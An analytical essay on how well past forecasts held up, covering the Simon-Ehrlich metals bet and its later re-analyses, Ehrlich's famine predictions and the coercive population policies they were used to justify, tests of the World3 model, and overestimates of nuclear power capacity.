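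The data from Kiel and colleagues are less decisive than their conclusion that Ehrlich would have won most of the bets "by a wide margin". Bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods amount to far fewer than 99 separate tests. The years from 1900 to 2008 contain only ten full decades that do not overlap, and a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads six or more times 38% of the time. An average gain can also mislead. If a metal doubles in price in one decade and halves in the next, Ehrlich gains 100% and then loses 50%, for an average gain of 25%, although the metal's price is back where it started.

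The result without war years has a different weakness. The contract's war clause concerned a single date, but Pooley and Tupy used it to drop a third of their periods. Their percentages imply that Ehrlich had won about 28 of the 37 periods they dropped. Some of these wins probably did reflect wartime demand for metal. But Pooley and Tupy also dropped years of the War on Terror, which began in 2001 and overlapped with the rapid growth of Chinese cities and industry. Kirchner attributes that period's surge in commodity prices largely to China. Demand from city-building is the kind Ehrlich expected to cause trouble, so there is little reason to exclude it.

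The result also depends on which commodities are counted. Kirchner uses real price series for 42 commodities, which the economist David Jacks compiled and updated to 2024. In 2010, three of Ehrlich's metals (chromium, copper and nickel) cost more than in 1980, but the index of all 42 commodities was lower. Ehrlich would have won a bet on those three metals and lost one on the full set. By 2024, of the three, only chromium and copper still cost more than in 1980, and the index was still below its 1980 level.

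Who wins a bet on copper prices depends on the starting date. Copper cost more in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900, so for a bet ending in 2024, Ehrlich wins if it starts in 1980 and Simon wins if it starts in 1900. Ehrlich pointed out that his five metals had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. He may have expected that rise to continue, which was risky because metal prices tend to swing up and down for decades at a time.

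Collins, in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, thinks Ehrlich was unwise to bet at all, because most resources become cheaper in the long run. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, reach nearly the opposite view. They treat Simon as a short seller, an investor who sells a borrowed asset and profits if its price falls before he has to buy it back, and Ehrlich chose what Simon would sell short. Using what each man could have known in 1980, they find that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals and their amounts carefully. On their account he lost partly because he bet badly, and the result of a badly designed bet is weak evidence of whether the world is running short of metal.

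### Real prices and time prices

The re-runs of the bet disagree partly because they use different deflators to compare metal prices across years. According to Pooley and Tupy, the nominal price of the five-metal basket rose about 30-fold from 1900 to 2019, while the hourly income of blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold. The basket's time price, meaning the hours of work needed to buy it, therefore fell by 87%. But American consumer prices also rose about 30-fold, so the basket's real price hardly changed.

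Almost all of the fall in the time price therefore comes from wage growth, which makes the time price a much harder test for Ehrlich. Workers' real income grew by about 1.75% a year over those years, or 19% in a typical decade, so the real price of his metals would have had to rise by more than 19% for him to win a bet on time prices.

Pooley and Tupy argue that fully understanding abundance requires comparing prices with incomes. Ehrlich had warned that population growth would make people poorer, so the growth in wages counts against him. But wage growth is not evidence about whether metals became scarcer, and the 1980 contract used inflation-adjusted prices.

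### What a metal's price can show

Even after adjustment with the right deflator, prices move for reasons other than scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list several, among them business cycles, political upheaval, speculation and cartels. In 1980 a council of producing and consuming countries was supporting the price of tin by buying up metal. The council ran out of money in 1985 and the price collapsed. Tin was one of the two metals in the bet that fell most, and its fall had a lot to do with the end of price support and probably very little to do with how much tin was left. Tin was also an odd choice for the bet, which Simon had meant to limit to materials outside government control.

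Suppose Ehrlich had been right and a metal's real price was rising by 1% a year, but temporary causes typically pushed the result of any bet up or down by 40%. Over ten years the trend would add only about 10%, so he would win about 60% of the time. Over 50 years the trend would add much more than the temporary effects, and he would win about 90% of the time. The drawback, as Henderson says, is that one of the bettors might die before such a long bet is settled.

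Ritchie therefore gives more weight to the long series than to any count of decades. The metals cost about as much in real terms as they did in 1900, with chromium a possible exception, and she cites research that finds mineral prices "basically trend-less" as far back as 1840. Prices stayed level while annual production grew 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Mining companies could hardly have increased output that much without a large rise in price if they had been running out of workable ore. This long record is stronger evidence for Simon's side than his winning the bet.

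But Simon claimed that shortages usually leave resources cheaper than before, and flat prices don't show that. Kirchner reports that of Ehrlich's metals, only copper and nickel cost less in 2024 than in 1900, and that Jacks finds a modest upward trend in the prices of 42 commodities since 1950. Kirchner still considers the record closer to Simon's view than to Ehrlich's, since any rise has been small during a period when most of the world stopped being poor. That seems reasonable. The steep rises Ehrlich forecast did not happen, and the steady falls Simon forecast did happen in time prices, though not clearly in real prices.

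Prices are also limited in what they can show. The price of copper depends on what it costs to dig up the next tonne and on what traders expect over the following years. We can learn little from it about the ore that people will need in 300 years. It also leaves out any pollution that the mine's owner doesn't pay for, and pollution was a large part of what worried Ehrlich. In a later book he wrote that he and his colleagues had considered renewable resources, such as soil and forests, more important than metals, but went along with the bet anyway. Ritchie also finds it unclear why he agreed to bet on metals, since much of his work was about food.

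### The rematch that Simon refused

After winning, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000, on any resource and over any period Ehrlich chose. The two never agreed on terms. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider instead offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends getting worse over ten years. They expected a warmer climate and more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. They also predicted less farmland, firewood and ocean fish per person, smaller tropical forests, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity.

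Simon refused all 15. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track". He wanted to bet on how well people lived, and suggested life expectancy, food supply, fish consumption (including farmed fish), and deaths from skin cancer.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their results at length in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It. At the end of the ten years, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. If nobody had paid for those three, Simon would have lost $10,000. With the latest data available in 2021, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, with three still uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted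 but later fell sharply. Desrochers and colleagues sympathise with Simon, which makes their 11-to-one result against him easier to trust.

Simon's own measures, by contrast, improved, except for skin cancer, which got slightly worse. World life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 by 2.6 years by 2004 and by 6.5 years by 2018. Food supply per person increased, and fish consumption per person grew by 7% over the ten years to 2004. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism.

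Their conclusion depends on what one thinks the two sides disagreed about. Several of the 15 trends would have gone in Ehrlich's favor even in the world Simon expected. As people get richer, they stop cooking with firewood, so they have less of it per person. As yields rise, farmers need less land to feed each person. Anyone who accepted basic chemistry expected carbon dioxide to rise while people burned more coal and oil each year. If both sides would have made the same forecast, we can't learn from the outcome which of them understands the world better. Caplan argues that a bet is informative because both sides agreed to the measure beforehand, since anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them.

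Simon's measures have a similar but less obvious problem. He expected people to live longer, but someone who believed in overshoot would have expected the same for a time. In World3's standard run, food and industrial output per person keep rising for decades while the resources they depend on shrink. On that view, living standards would have kept improving until at least 2004 while forests and fisheries declined, which is roughly what happened. The combined record therefore counts heavily against *The Population Bomb*, which had predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but much less against a believer in overshoot who expected living standards to decline in the middle of the twenty-first century.

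Caplan draws a more hopeful lesson from the rematch. He notes that the list consists of "15 mild-mannered claims" without Ehrlich's usual hyperbole, and he attributes this to the prospect of losing money. This is plausible, and the England remark supports it, because Ehrlich had no money at stake when he made it. But bettors also look for claims they are sure to win, which makes a list more accurate without making it more relevant to the dispute.

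### Timber and oil

Simon later lost a similar bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. By 1997 he expected to lose and paid early, and prices did stay higher. Timber had been the main exception to falling costs in Barnett and Morse's study of American resources, so Simon had chosen one of the materials least likely to support his general claim.

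John Tierney, a journalist and friend of Simon's, made the 1980 bet famous. His 1990 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, whose opening appears in Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*, described it as a contest between "the Cassandra and the Dr. Pangloss of our era". In August 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, Tierney made his own bet with Matthew Simmons, a Houston banker who thought Saudi oil production was close to its peak. Each bet $5,000, Simmons that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars, and Tierney that it would not. Simon's widow, Rita, paid half of Tierney's stake.

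For a while Simmons seemed to have a chance, as oil reached $145 a barrel in 2008. But the price fell below $50 in the financial crisis and averaged about $80 in 2010, or $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died in August 2010, and his colleagues paid Tierney.

Tierney won because of the $200 threshold. The real price had risen from $65 to $71, so Simmons would have won a small amount under the 1980 terms, which depended only on whether the price went up. The economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi made that simpler kind of bet in 2000 and lost. He bet South that the real price of oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25 by 2010, and he had to pay $1,242. The $6 increase was not the crisis Simmons had predicted, and a threshold makes a bet more informative if the two sides disagree mainly about how large a change will be.

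### What a bet can settle

The 1980 bet settled whether five metals would be cheaper in real terms ten years later. Ehrlich had agreed to the measure and the date, so he could not fairly object afterwards that metals were the wrong measure. The result also showed that he had been overconfident about the near future, at least for metals. A bet can settle a question like this even between people who want opposite policies, because they can check a price without sharing values.

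The bet could not settle the wider dispute, though many people treated it as if it had. Kiel and colleagues rightly object to its use as an argument against environmental regulation, which mostly deals with pollution and other harms that have little to do with metal prices. Sabin wonders, in Kestenbaum's report, whether the bet "poisoned the waters" by encouraging people to frame environmental debates as a choice between certain catastrophe and everything being fine. People argued for two more decades over who should have won, which suggests that the bet changed few minds. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* observes that Malthusian assumptions still turn up in debates over energy, food and immigration.

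By 1995, Simon and Ehrlich may have disagreed less about the next ten years than either admitted. Ehrlich chose to bet on forests, fisheries and species, and Simon on how long people lived and how much they ate, because each picked the measures he thought mattered. A person could have accepted both sets of forecasts and still had to decide how much forest a longer life is worth, which later measurements could not have settled.

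Simon and Ehrlich still disagreed about whether damage to soil, forests and fisheries would eventually make people worse off, which evidence could settle. Neither list tested this, because Ehrlich's covered only the damage and Simon's covered only human welfare. They could have bet on whether harvests would grow more slowly in the countries losing the most soil, or whether incomes would fall in ports where the fish had gone. Such a bet would have required Ehrlich to show that the losses he cared about hurt people, and Simon to put money on people finding substitutes where they needed them most.

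## Whether famine and collapse came

None of those bets covered the forecast that made Ehrlich famous, that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Newspapers returned to it when he died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The *New York Times* wrote above its obituary that his predictions had proved "premature", and a columnist in the *Los Angeles Times* asked which ones. That is hard to answer because several predictions that circulated after his death are not quite what he wrote.

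### What Ehrlich predicted

In a 1967 *New Scientist* article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), Ehrlich put the famines "between 1970 and 1985". He narrowed this to the 1970s in the first edition of *The Population Bomb*, then widened it to the 1970s and 1980s in his 1971 revision. He wrote in both editions that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", so the deadline moved from 1977 to 1980 without comment.

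| Claim | Where he made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Book, 1968 | Famines killed a few million |
| The world death rate will rise substantially | Book, 1968 | It fell |
| India will not feed itself by 1971, "if ever" | Book, 1968 | It imported grain until the mid-1970s, then hardly any by 1980 |
| American birth rates will soon rise | Book, 1968 | They rose until 1970, then fell to a record low by 1976 |
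| The United States will need 600 billion gallons of water a day in 1984 | Book, 1968 | It used about 400 billion in 1985 |
| At least ten million will starve in each year of the 1970s | Revised edition, 1971 | Depends on what counts as starving |
| Even odds that England will not exist in 2000 | Speech, about 1971 | It still existed |

The book also quotes the agricultural economist Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that India would harvest between 88 and 96 million tons of grain a year for the next two or three years. The harvest passed 99 million tons in 1969–70 and reached 108 million a year later.

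Some of Ehrlich's most quoted predictions come from fictional scenarios he wrote, not from forecasts. *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong — But He Still Changed the World* (Ridley, 2026) lists a warning that pesticides would cut American life expectancy to 42 by 1980. That figure and the 200,000 smog deaths in the Los Angeles Times column both come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", an invented history of the 1970s that Ehrlich published in *Ramparts* magazine in 1969. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, mentions 65 million Americans starving in the 1980s, which comes from a similar piece that Ehrlich wrote in 1970 as if looking back from 2000. A fair score leaves these predictions out, though his critics are not entirely to blame for the confusion, because Ehrlich himself had blurred the line between scenario and forecast.

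One real forecast was worse than anything in the book's prologue. Ridley quotes Ehrlich's claim that within a decade "at least 100-200 million people per year" would be starving to death. Ridley dates the claim to 1968, though others trace it to a 1970 magazine interview. The world then had 3.5 billion people and a death rate of 12 per thousand, so about 42 million died each year from all causes. Ehrlich's forecast meant that starvation alone would kill two to five times as many.

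### Food, famine and deaths

The famines of the 1970s killed people mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. Even a high estimate of the deaths is a small fraction of Ehrlich's number. Ridley counts about 30 million deaths in large famines in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. But most of the 1960s deaths occurred in the Chinese famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and was over by 1962. Much of the decline is therefore due to the end of one government's policies, and the 1970s are the better test of what Ehrlich wrote.

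Starvation deaths are hard to count, as Ehrlich explained in 1968, because hungry people often die of a disease they would otherwise have survived. By a narrow definition, hunger and malnutrition killed about 212,000 people in 2019, according to Noahpinion. The number is far larger if it includes all deaths to which hunger contributed. Researchers now link nearly half of all deaths of children under five to undernutrition. If the same share applied in 1970, when about 17 million young children died, hunger contributed to some 8 million of those deaths, not far below the ten million a year in the revised edition. Ehrlich's estimate of the toll at the time was therefore not absurd, but he was wrong to expect it to grow.

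The overall death rate avoids the problem because it counts deaths from every cause. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reports that it fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023. A young population can have a low death rate even if its health is poor. Life expectancy, which is not distorted by the population's age mix, rose from 57 years to 73.

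Food per person, measured in calories, has grown by more than a third since the 1960s. Reason also says that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% in 1969–71 to 8.2% in 2024. The second figure is the UN's estimate for the whole world. The share for developing countries alone would be about 10%, which is still far below 37%. Roughly 670 million people are now undernourished, compared with more than 900 million in 1970, although the world's population has more than doubled.

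Birth rates fell too. In over half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep the population steady. The United Nations expects world population, now 8.3 billion, to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

### Why the famines did not come

Ehrlich knew about the new high-yield grains and wrote that the programme to grow them had the "highest potential for reducing the scale of the coming famines". Under good conditions, the new varieties could at least double yields. Farmers had planted about 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season, and Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, thought the area might double the next year. West Pakistan expected a wheat harvest 10% above its record.

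A reader in 1968 could have estimated how much this might achieve. If a country's population grows by 2.5% a year, it needs 28% more food after ten years to keep the amount per person the same. Seeds that double the yield would supply this if farmers planted them on 28% of the cropland. This was demanding because the seeds needed irrigation and fertiliser, and poor farmers could not always get credit. Ehrlich gave these reasons for doubt and also worried about pests. He was right that success was uncertain, but he stated flatly in the prologue that the battle to feed humanity was over.

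He also considered no case in which people ate better. He wrote that the existing level of misery would last for perhaps two more decades if the optimists were correct, and that massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest if the pessimists were.

Ehrlich showed a similar bias in how he treated the weather. He took the poor harvests of 1965 and 1966 as the trend, though he conceded that India's monsoons had failed before them. In 1966 the average person had 2% less to eat, which he called a "shocking defeat" in the war on hunger. When food per person then rose by 5% or 6% in 1967, he put it down largely to good weather.

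Ehrlich also dismissed falling birth rates. He compared optimists to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below on 22 December and announces that spring is coming. But world population growth was close to its peak rate when he wrote, and the rate has since fallen by more than half. Ben Wattenberg, a writer who debated Ehrlich for years, pointed out in 1970 that American birth rates were already declining. In 1968 Ehrlich had described Taiwan and Korea as moving from high to low population growth, yet in the 1971 edition he wrote that there was "no sign" of most poor countries doing the same.

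Raymond Ewell, one of the experts Ehrlich quoted on India, thought the country might feed 200 million more people by 1990 or 2000, but not by 1980, so the disagreement was about speed. Ehrlich argued that better harvests could only delay famine unless population growth slowed, which is correct in the very long run. The delay lasted long enough for birth rates to fall, mostly without the compulsion he thought might be necessary.

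### Testing World3

*The Limits to Growth* predicted a likely collapse by 2072, which is still decades away, and its standard run puts the decline in the twenty-first century. The book nevertheless often appears beside *The Population Bomb* in lists of failed predictions.

Researchers have instead tested World3 by comparing its curves with what has happened so far. Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, published the best-known early test, *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). He compared data for 1970–2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, one with many added technologies, and the stable world. The standard run matched best on most measures, including population, food and industrial output per person.

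Some quantities in World3 have no exact counterpart in official statistics. Turner used carbon dioxide to represent long-lived pollution, and a high and a low estimate of remaining fuel to represent resources. He could measure population quite well, but pollution and resources, the two quantities that cause collapse in the model, were much harder to measure.

Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with about twenty more years of data and four runs of the 2004 version of the model. For ten variables, she measured how far each run was from the data and whether it was changing at the right rate. The run with a stabilised world fitted worst. Two runs fitted best, about equally well. One had doubled resources and ends in a steep decline, and the other had rapid technical progress and ends in a much milder one. These two runs separate mainly after 2020, so she could not tell from her data which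 path the world was on. She found that growth stops fairly soon in both, but some news reports said she had found that collapse was on schedule.

A good fit is weak evidence here, as an invented example shows. Suppose a town pumps 10 million litres from its well in the first year and 5% more each year after that. One geologist thinks the well holds 1,000 million litres, and another thinks it holds 3,000 million. The water runs out after about 37 years if the first is right, and after about 57 if the second is. Both geologists predict exactly the same pumping for the first 36 years, so thirty years of accurate predictions would give the town no reason to prefer one to the other. It would have to measure the water level to choose between them.

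The same is true of World3. Data from the growth phase can rule out a model in which growth should have stopped by 2000. But extending the trends of the 1960s would also have predicted much of the growth that followed. Evidence about a turn from growth to decline has to come from its supposed causes, such as the share of investment that goes into mining poorer ores, or the damage that pollution does to harvests. Metal prices have been roughly flat in real terms for over a century, so they give little sign so far that extraction is depriving the rest of the economy of capital.

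In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust the model's parameters repeatedly until its curves fit the historical data more closely. The refitted model still showed overshoot and collapse. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later than before, but the decline still began within roughly the next decade.

The result from Nebel and colleagues answers critics who thought that overshoot came from bad estimates in 1972, but not the Sussex researchers or the economists, who objected to how the model works. Nebel and colleagues kept a fixed stock of resources and the same links between pollution, food and health, and fitting the model to a period of growth can't test those assumptions. Their result can be checked soon, though. If industrial output and food per person are still rising steadily in the 2040s, the refitted model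 will have failed.

### The defence that the warnings worked

Some of Ehrlich's defenders argue that his warning was a self-defeating forecast. They would have to show that the forecast depended on what people did, that people acted because of the warning, and that their action was enough to change the outcome.

Lake Erie comes fairly close to being a case where warnings led to a remedy. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that the lake had died and that Lake Michigan would soon follow. Many scientists were giving similar warnings and had identified phosphorus from sewage and detergents as a main cause. In 1972 the United States and Canada agreed to reduce phosphorus pollution. Over the following years the algae retreated and the fishing recovered. The agreement came after the warnings and addressed the cause scientists had identified, though Ehrlich was only one of many people raising the alarm.

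The famine forecast does badly on the same tests. Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he had already ruled out the defence his supporters now offer. The Los Angeles Times column rejects that defence for this reason.

The work also began too early for Ehrlich's warning to have prompted it. Norman Borlaug, the American plant scientist who bred the new wheats, started in Mexico in 1944. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960 and released its most famous variety in 1966. Farmers were already planting the new varieties when *The Population Bomb* appeared, as the book itself records. Noahpinion argues that these scientists did not need Ehrlich to tell them that a growing population would be hard to feed.

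Older and more modest warnings have a better claim to have helped prevent famine. Ehrlich mentions a 1959 prediction by the Indian government that food production would fall seriously short of the population's needs by 1965–66. That warning left time to do something about farming, and fear of hunger did much to draw money and talent into crop research. So neo-Malthusian worry may well have helped, but the help came before 1968.

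Family planning also began too early for Ehrlich's warning to have started it, and it works too slowly to have prevented the famines he predicted. India had run an official programme since 1951. American government spending on birth control was due to rise from $33 million in 1967 to $56 million in 1968, before most people had heard of Ehrlich. He did add to the pressure afterwards. The Conversation's *A long fuse* notes that he became the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth and appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) credits Ehrlich's book with encouraging access to contraception around the world.

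Suppose, very generously, that the book cut births in developing countries by 5% from 1970 onwards. About 100 million babies were born there each year, so after ten years there would have been 50 million fewer small children in a population of about 3.3 billion. A population 1.5% smaller, missing only those who ate least, could not have turned mass starvation into rising food supplies. Ehrlich himself had written that "Even drastic population control measures need decades to work".

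The defence that the warning worked applies better to *The Limits to Growth*, which presented collapse as avoidable. But it is too early to make that claim, because the decline it described is not due yet.

### What the forecasts were used to justify

Ehrlich's forecast led him to recommend withholding food from some countries. He saw "no rational choice" except some version of the plan in William and Paul Paddock's book *Famine—1975!*. The plan was a form of triage in which the United States would send food only to countries that it could make self-sufficient. Ehrlich suggested that West Pakistan might receive aid but not East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Paddocks thought that India was probably beyond help, but it recovered within about ten years.

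Ehrlich also supported forced sterilisation. An Indian official, S. Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

In 1975 Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, and a mass sterilisation campaign followed. Ridley says that officials required sterilisation for permits, rations and housing, and that more than 8 million people were sterilised. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* reports that about 6 million men were sterilised in a single year, some after police rounded them up.

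Ehrlich's influence on the campaign is less certain than these accounts suggest. The Washington Examiner traces the campaign's roots to his book, but in it he credits the proposal to Chandrasekhar and says that people in India had recently been discussing it. Ridley writes that Ehrlich was astounded when people objected to the American government taking up his suggestion of tying food aid to population control. But in the 1968 book, Ehrlich is astounded that Americans are horrified by the *prospect* of such a policy, so the passage can't be evidence that Washington had followed him. Ridley also says that India faced the loss of World Bank loans in 1975 unless it began sterilising people. If so, foreign pressure mattered, but that does not show where the bank's officials got their views.

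Abuses were also common elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times column quotes the journalist Charles Mann, who found that health workers' pay in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan depended on how many intrauterine devices they inserted. Mann also reports coerced sterilisations in countries including Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged both India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy, but he gives no evidence for either link.

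The link between *The Limits to Growth* and policy in China is stronger and more specific than any shown for Ehrlich in India. Noahpinion calls it the key book in China's case, and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced the one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who learned of European population models influenced by the Club of Rome's work. The MIT team had not proposed a compulsory one-child limit, but models like theirs could make one look technically necessary.

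Noahpinion argues that coercion changed birth rates very little. India's 1975 campaign had no visible effect on the country's slow decline in fertility, and China's fertility had already fallen steeply before the one-child policy began. The evidence is fairly clear for India but less so for China, because Chinese officials had been pressing couples to marry later and have fewer children throughout the 1970s, often harshly.

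Ehrlich did not design these programmes, and governments had their own reasons for them. But he told millions of readers that catastrophe was certain and that only brutal decisions could limit it. His argument relied heavily on that certainty, because a person who thought famine was merely possible would have found forced surgery much harder to defend.

### "Premature" or false

A forecast that misses its date is false. Calling it premature also implies that the event is still coming, but the evidence suggests that mass famine caused by overpopulation is not. The undernourished share of people in poor countries has fallen by about three-quarters since 1970, and population growth keeps slowing. Famines still occur, but the recent ones, in Sudan and Gaza, struck people caught in wars.

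Ehrlich's admirers mostly defended him on broader grounds. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, describes a crusader who believed scientists had a responsibility to speak out, and *PNAS* later published a tribute. The most direct defence appears in MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), a collection from a network Ehrlich helped to found. In it, Sustainable Population Australia takes the world's gain of 5 billion people since 1968 as a sign that the "general thrust" of his work was correct. The figure counts against him at least as much, because he had expected starvation to stop growth long before the population rose that far. He wrote that if population levelled off at four or five billion, humanity would "still have a chance".

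Ehrlich conceded little. In a 2023 post that Ridley quotes, he admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones". In the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he said he would now give parts of the book "different emphasis". Dorling, writing in *Nature*, concluded that events had not justified Ehrlich's stress on population.

Some of his ecological warnings have held up better. Noahpinion is scathing about his famine predictions but says he was right to worry about the loss of wild animals and their habitats. He also warned in *The Population Bomb* that a few degrees of warming or cooling could be catastrophic. He gave no date, so that warning can't have been premature, and he admitted that nobody could yet predict whether the planet would warm or cool.

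## Whether nuclear power met the hopes or the fears

Ehrlich gave no date for his warning about the climate, but most official forecasts of nuclear power did, usually 2000. American planners expected about twelve times the nuclear capacity the country actually had that year, and international planners expected about ten times what the world had.

### The forecasts beside the outcomes

The most quoted forecast is 1,200 GWe of nuclear capacity in the United States in 2000, but 98 GWe was running that year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits this forecast to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical office of the Department of Energy. That is probably a mistake, because Congress created the department only in 1977, and by then official expectations were much lower.

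The most likely source of the 1,200 GWe figure is the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972). Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives the AEC's 1974 range for 2000 as 850 to 1,400 GWe, which includes 1,200. The agency that took over the AEC's energy research lowered the bottom of the range to 625 GWe in 1975 and then to 380. By early 1979 the government expected about 340, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

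| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear capacity, 1980 | AEC, 1967 | About 150 GWe | About 55 GWe |
| US nuclear capacity, 2000 | AEC, probably 1972 | 1,200 GWe | 98 GWe |
| US nuclear capacity, 2000 | US government, early 1979 | 340 GWe | 98 GWe |
| World nuclear capacity, 2000 | IAEA, 1975 | 3,600 GWe, at most 5,300 | About 350 GWe |
| World nuclear capacity, 2000 | IAEA, 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 GWe | About 350 GWe |
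| French electricity use, 2000 | French planners, 1973 | 750 TWh | About 430 TWh |
| US energy use, 2000 | Average of forecasts before the oil embargo | 192 quads | About 99 quads |
| US energy use, 2000 | Lovins, 1976 | At most 95 quads | About 99 quads |
| Soft technologies' share of US energy, 2000 | Lovins, 1976 | About a third | About 6% for all renewables |

(A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units.)

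The 1975 world forecast seemed more plausible at the time than it does now. Nuclear capacity had grown from 7 to 92 GWe in ten years, or about 29% a year. Goodman and Krymm's forecast of 3,600 GWe, based on national experts' estimates and government plans, required growth of only about 16% a year. They also knew how unstable such forecasts were, and wrote that the outlook had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". American forecasts for 1980 had climbed through the 1960s but fell by about 30% between 1970 and 1974, even though oil and coal were becoming more expensive.

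Five years later, Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development* gave a range whose lower end was less than a third of the 1975 figure but still about three times too high.

In France, a bad forecast led the country to build a large reactor fleet that worked. Planners assumed that electricity use would double every ten years. The 1973 report behind the main reactor programme forecast demand of 750 TWh in 2000, which was 75% too high, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. The error was plain by the end of the 1970s, yet planners still projected 158 GWe of reactors for 2000. The state utility, EDF, cancelled no orders and ended up with 58 reactors and about 63 GWe, more than France needed. Global Chance blames this overcapacity for holding back efficiency and renewable electricity. But the reactors supplied more than three-quarters of French electricity,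 and EDF sold much of the surplus abroad. A country that wanted to burn less coal and oil could reasonably regard this as a success.

### Why the American forecast missed by so much

The twelvefold error in the American forecast has two main parts, an overestimate of total generating capacity and an overestimate of the nuclear share. The 7% growth that planners expected implied about 2,500 GWe of capacity of all kinds in 2000, and 1,200 GWe of reactors would have been 48% of it. The United States actually had about 810 GWe, of which reactors were 12%. The forecast was therefore about 3.1 times too high for total capacity and about four times too high for the nuclear share, which multiply to give the twelvefold error.

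Either mistake alone would have been serious. A planner who predicted total capacity correctly but still expected reactors to provide 48% of it would have forecast about 390 GWe of nuclear capacity.

Growth in demand for electricity slowed first, from 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without allowing for the economy or the price of electricity. That price had fallen in real terms for twenty years, but after 1970 it rose by about 4% a year. Utilities kept finishing power stations they had started during the boom, and their spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

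In 1972 the AEC commissioner Clarence Larson reported projections that electricity demand would at least triple in twenty years and that reactors would supply about half of it. But he pointed out in *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992* that these projections assumed past growth would continue, and he did not think anyone could be confident that it would. By 1992 electricity use had grown by about 75%, and reactors supplied about a fifth of the total.

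Forecasters were slow to adjust even after the oil embargo of 1973. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) reviewed more than twenty forecasts of total energy use. The forecasts made before the embargo averaged 192 quads for 2000. Lane preferred the later, conservation-minded ones and thought 120 to 150 quads was a suitable range, but even 120 was about 20% too high.

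Cancelled orders are the most visible part of the gap but account for little of it. American utilities ordered 246 GWe of reactors in all and had cancelled about 110 GWe by 1984. If 98 GWe was running in 2000, about 148 GWe of the ordered capacity had never been completed or had closed. Utilities never ordered the other 954 GWe of the forecast.

The industry's decline began years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though many people date it to the accident. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, counted more cancellations than new orders in both 1975 and 1976. Lanouette (1985), a journalist who had contributed to the congressional report, counted 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident and 61 in the years after it. Most of the reduction in the forecasts also came before the accident. The 1,200 GWe forecast was 1,102 GWe too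 high, and the government had cut 860 GWe of that excess, or 78%, by then.

Krymm and Charpentier thought that "human and political factors", not economics, explained the drop in orders, because reactors were still cheaper to run than stations burning imported oil. The comparison with oil made some sense for Japan or Italy, but an American utility usually had to choose between a reactor and a coal plant, and the cost of building reactors was rising faster than the cost of building coal plants.

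### Estimates and bills

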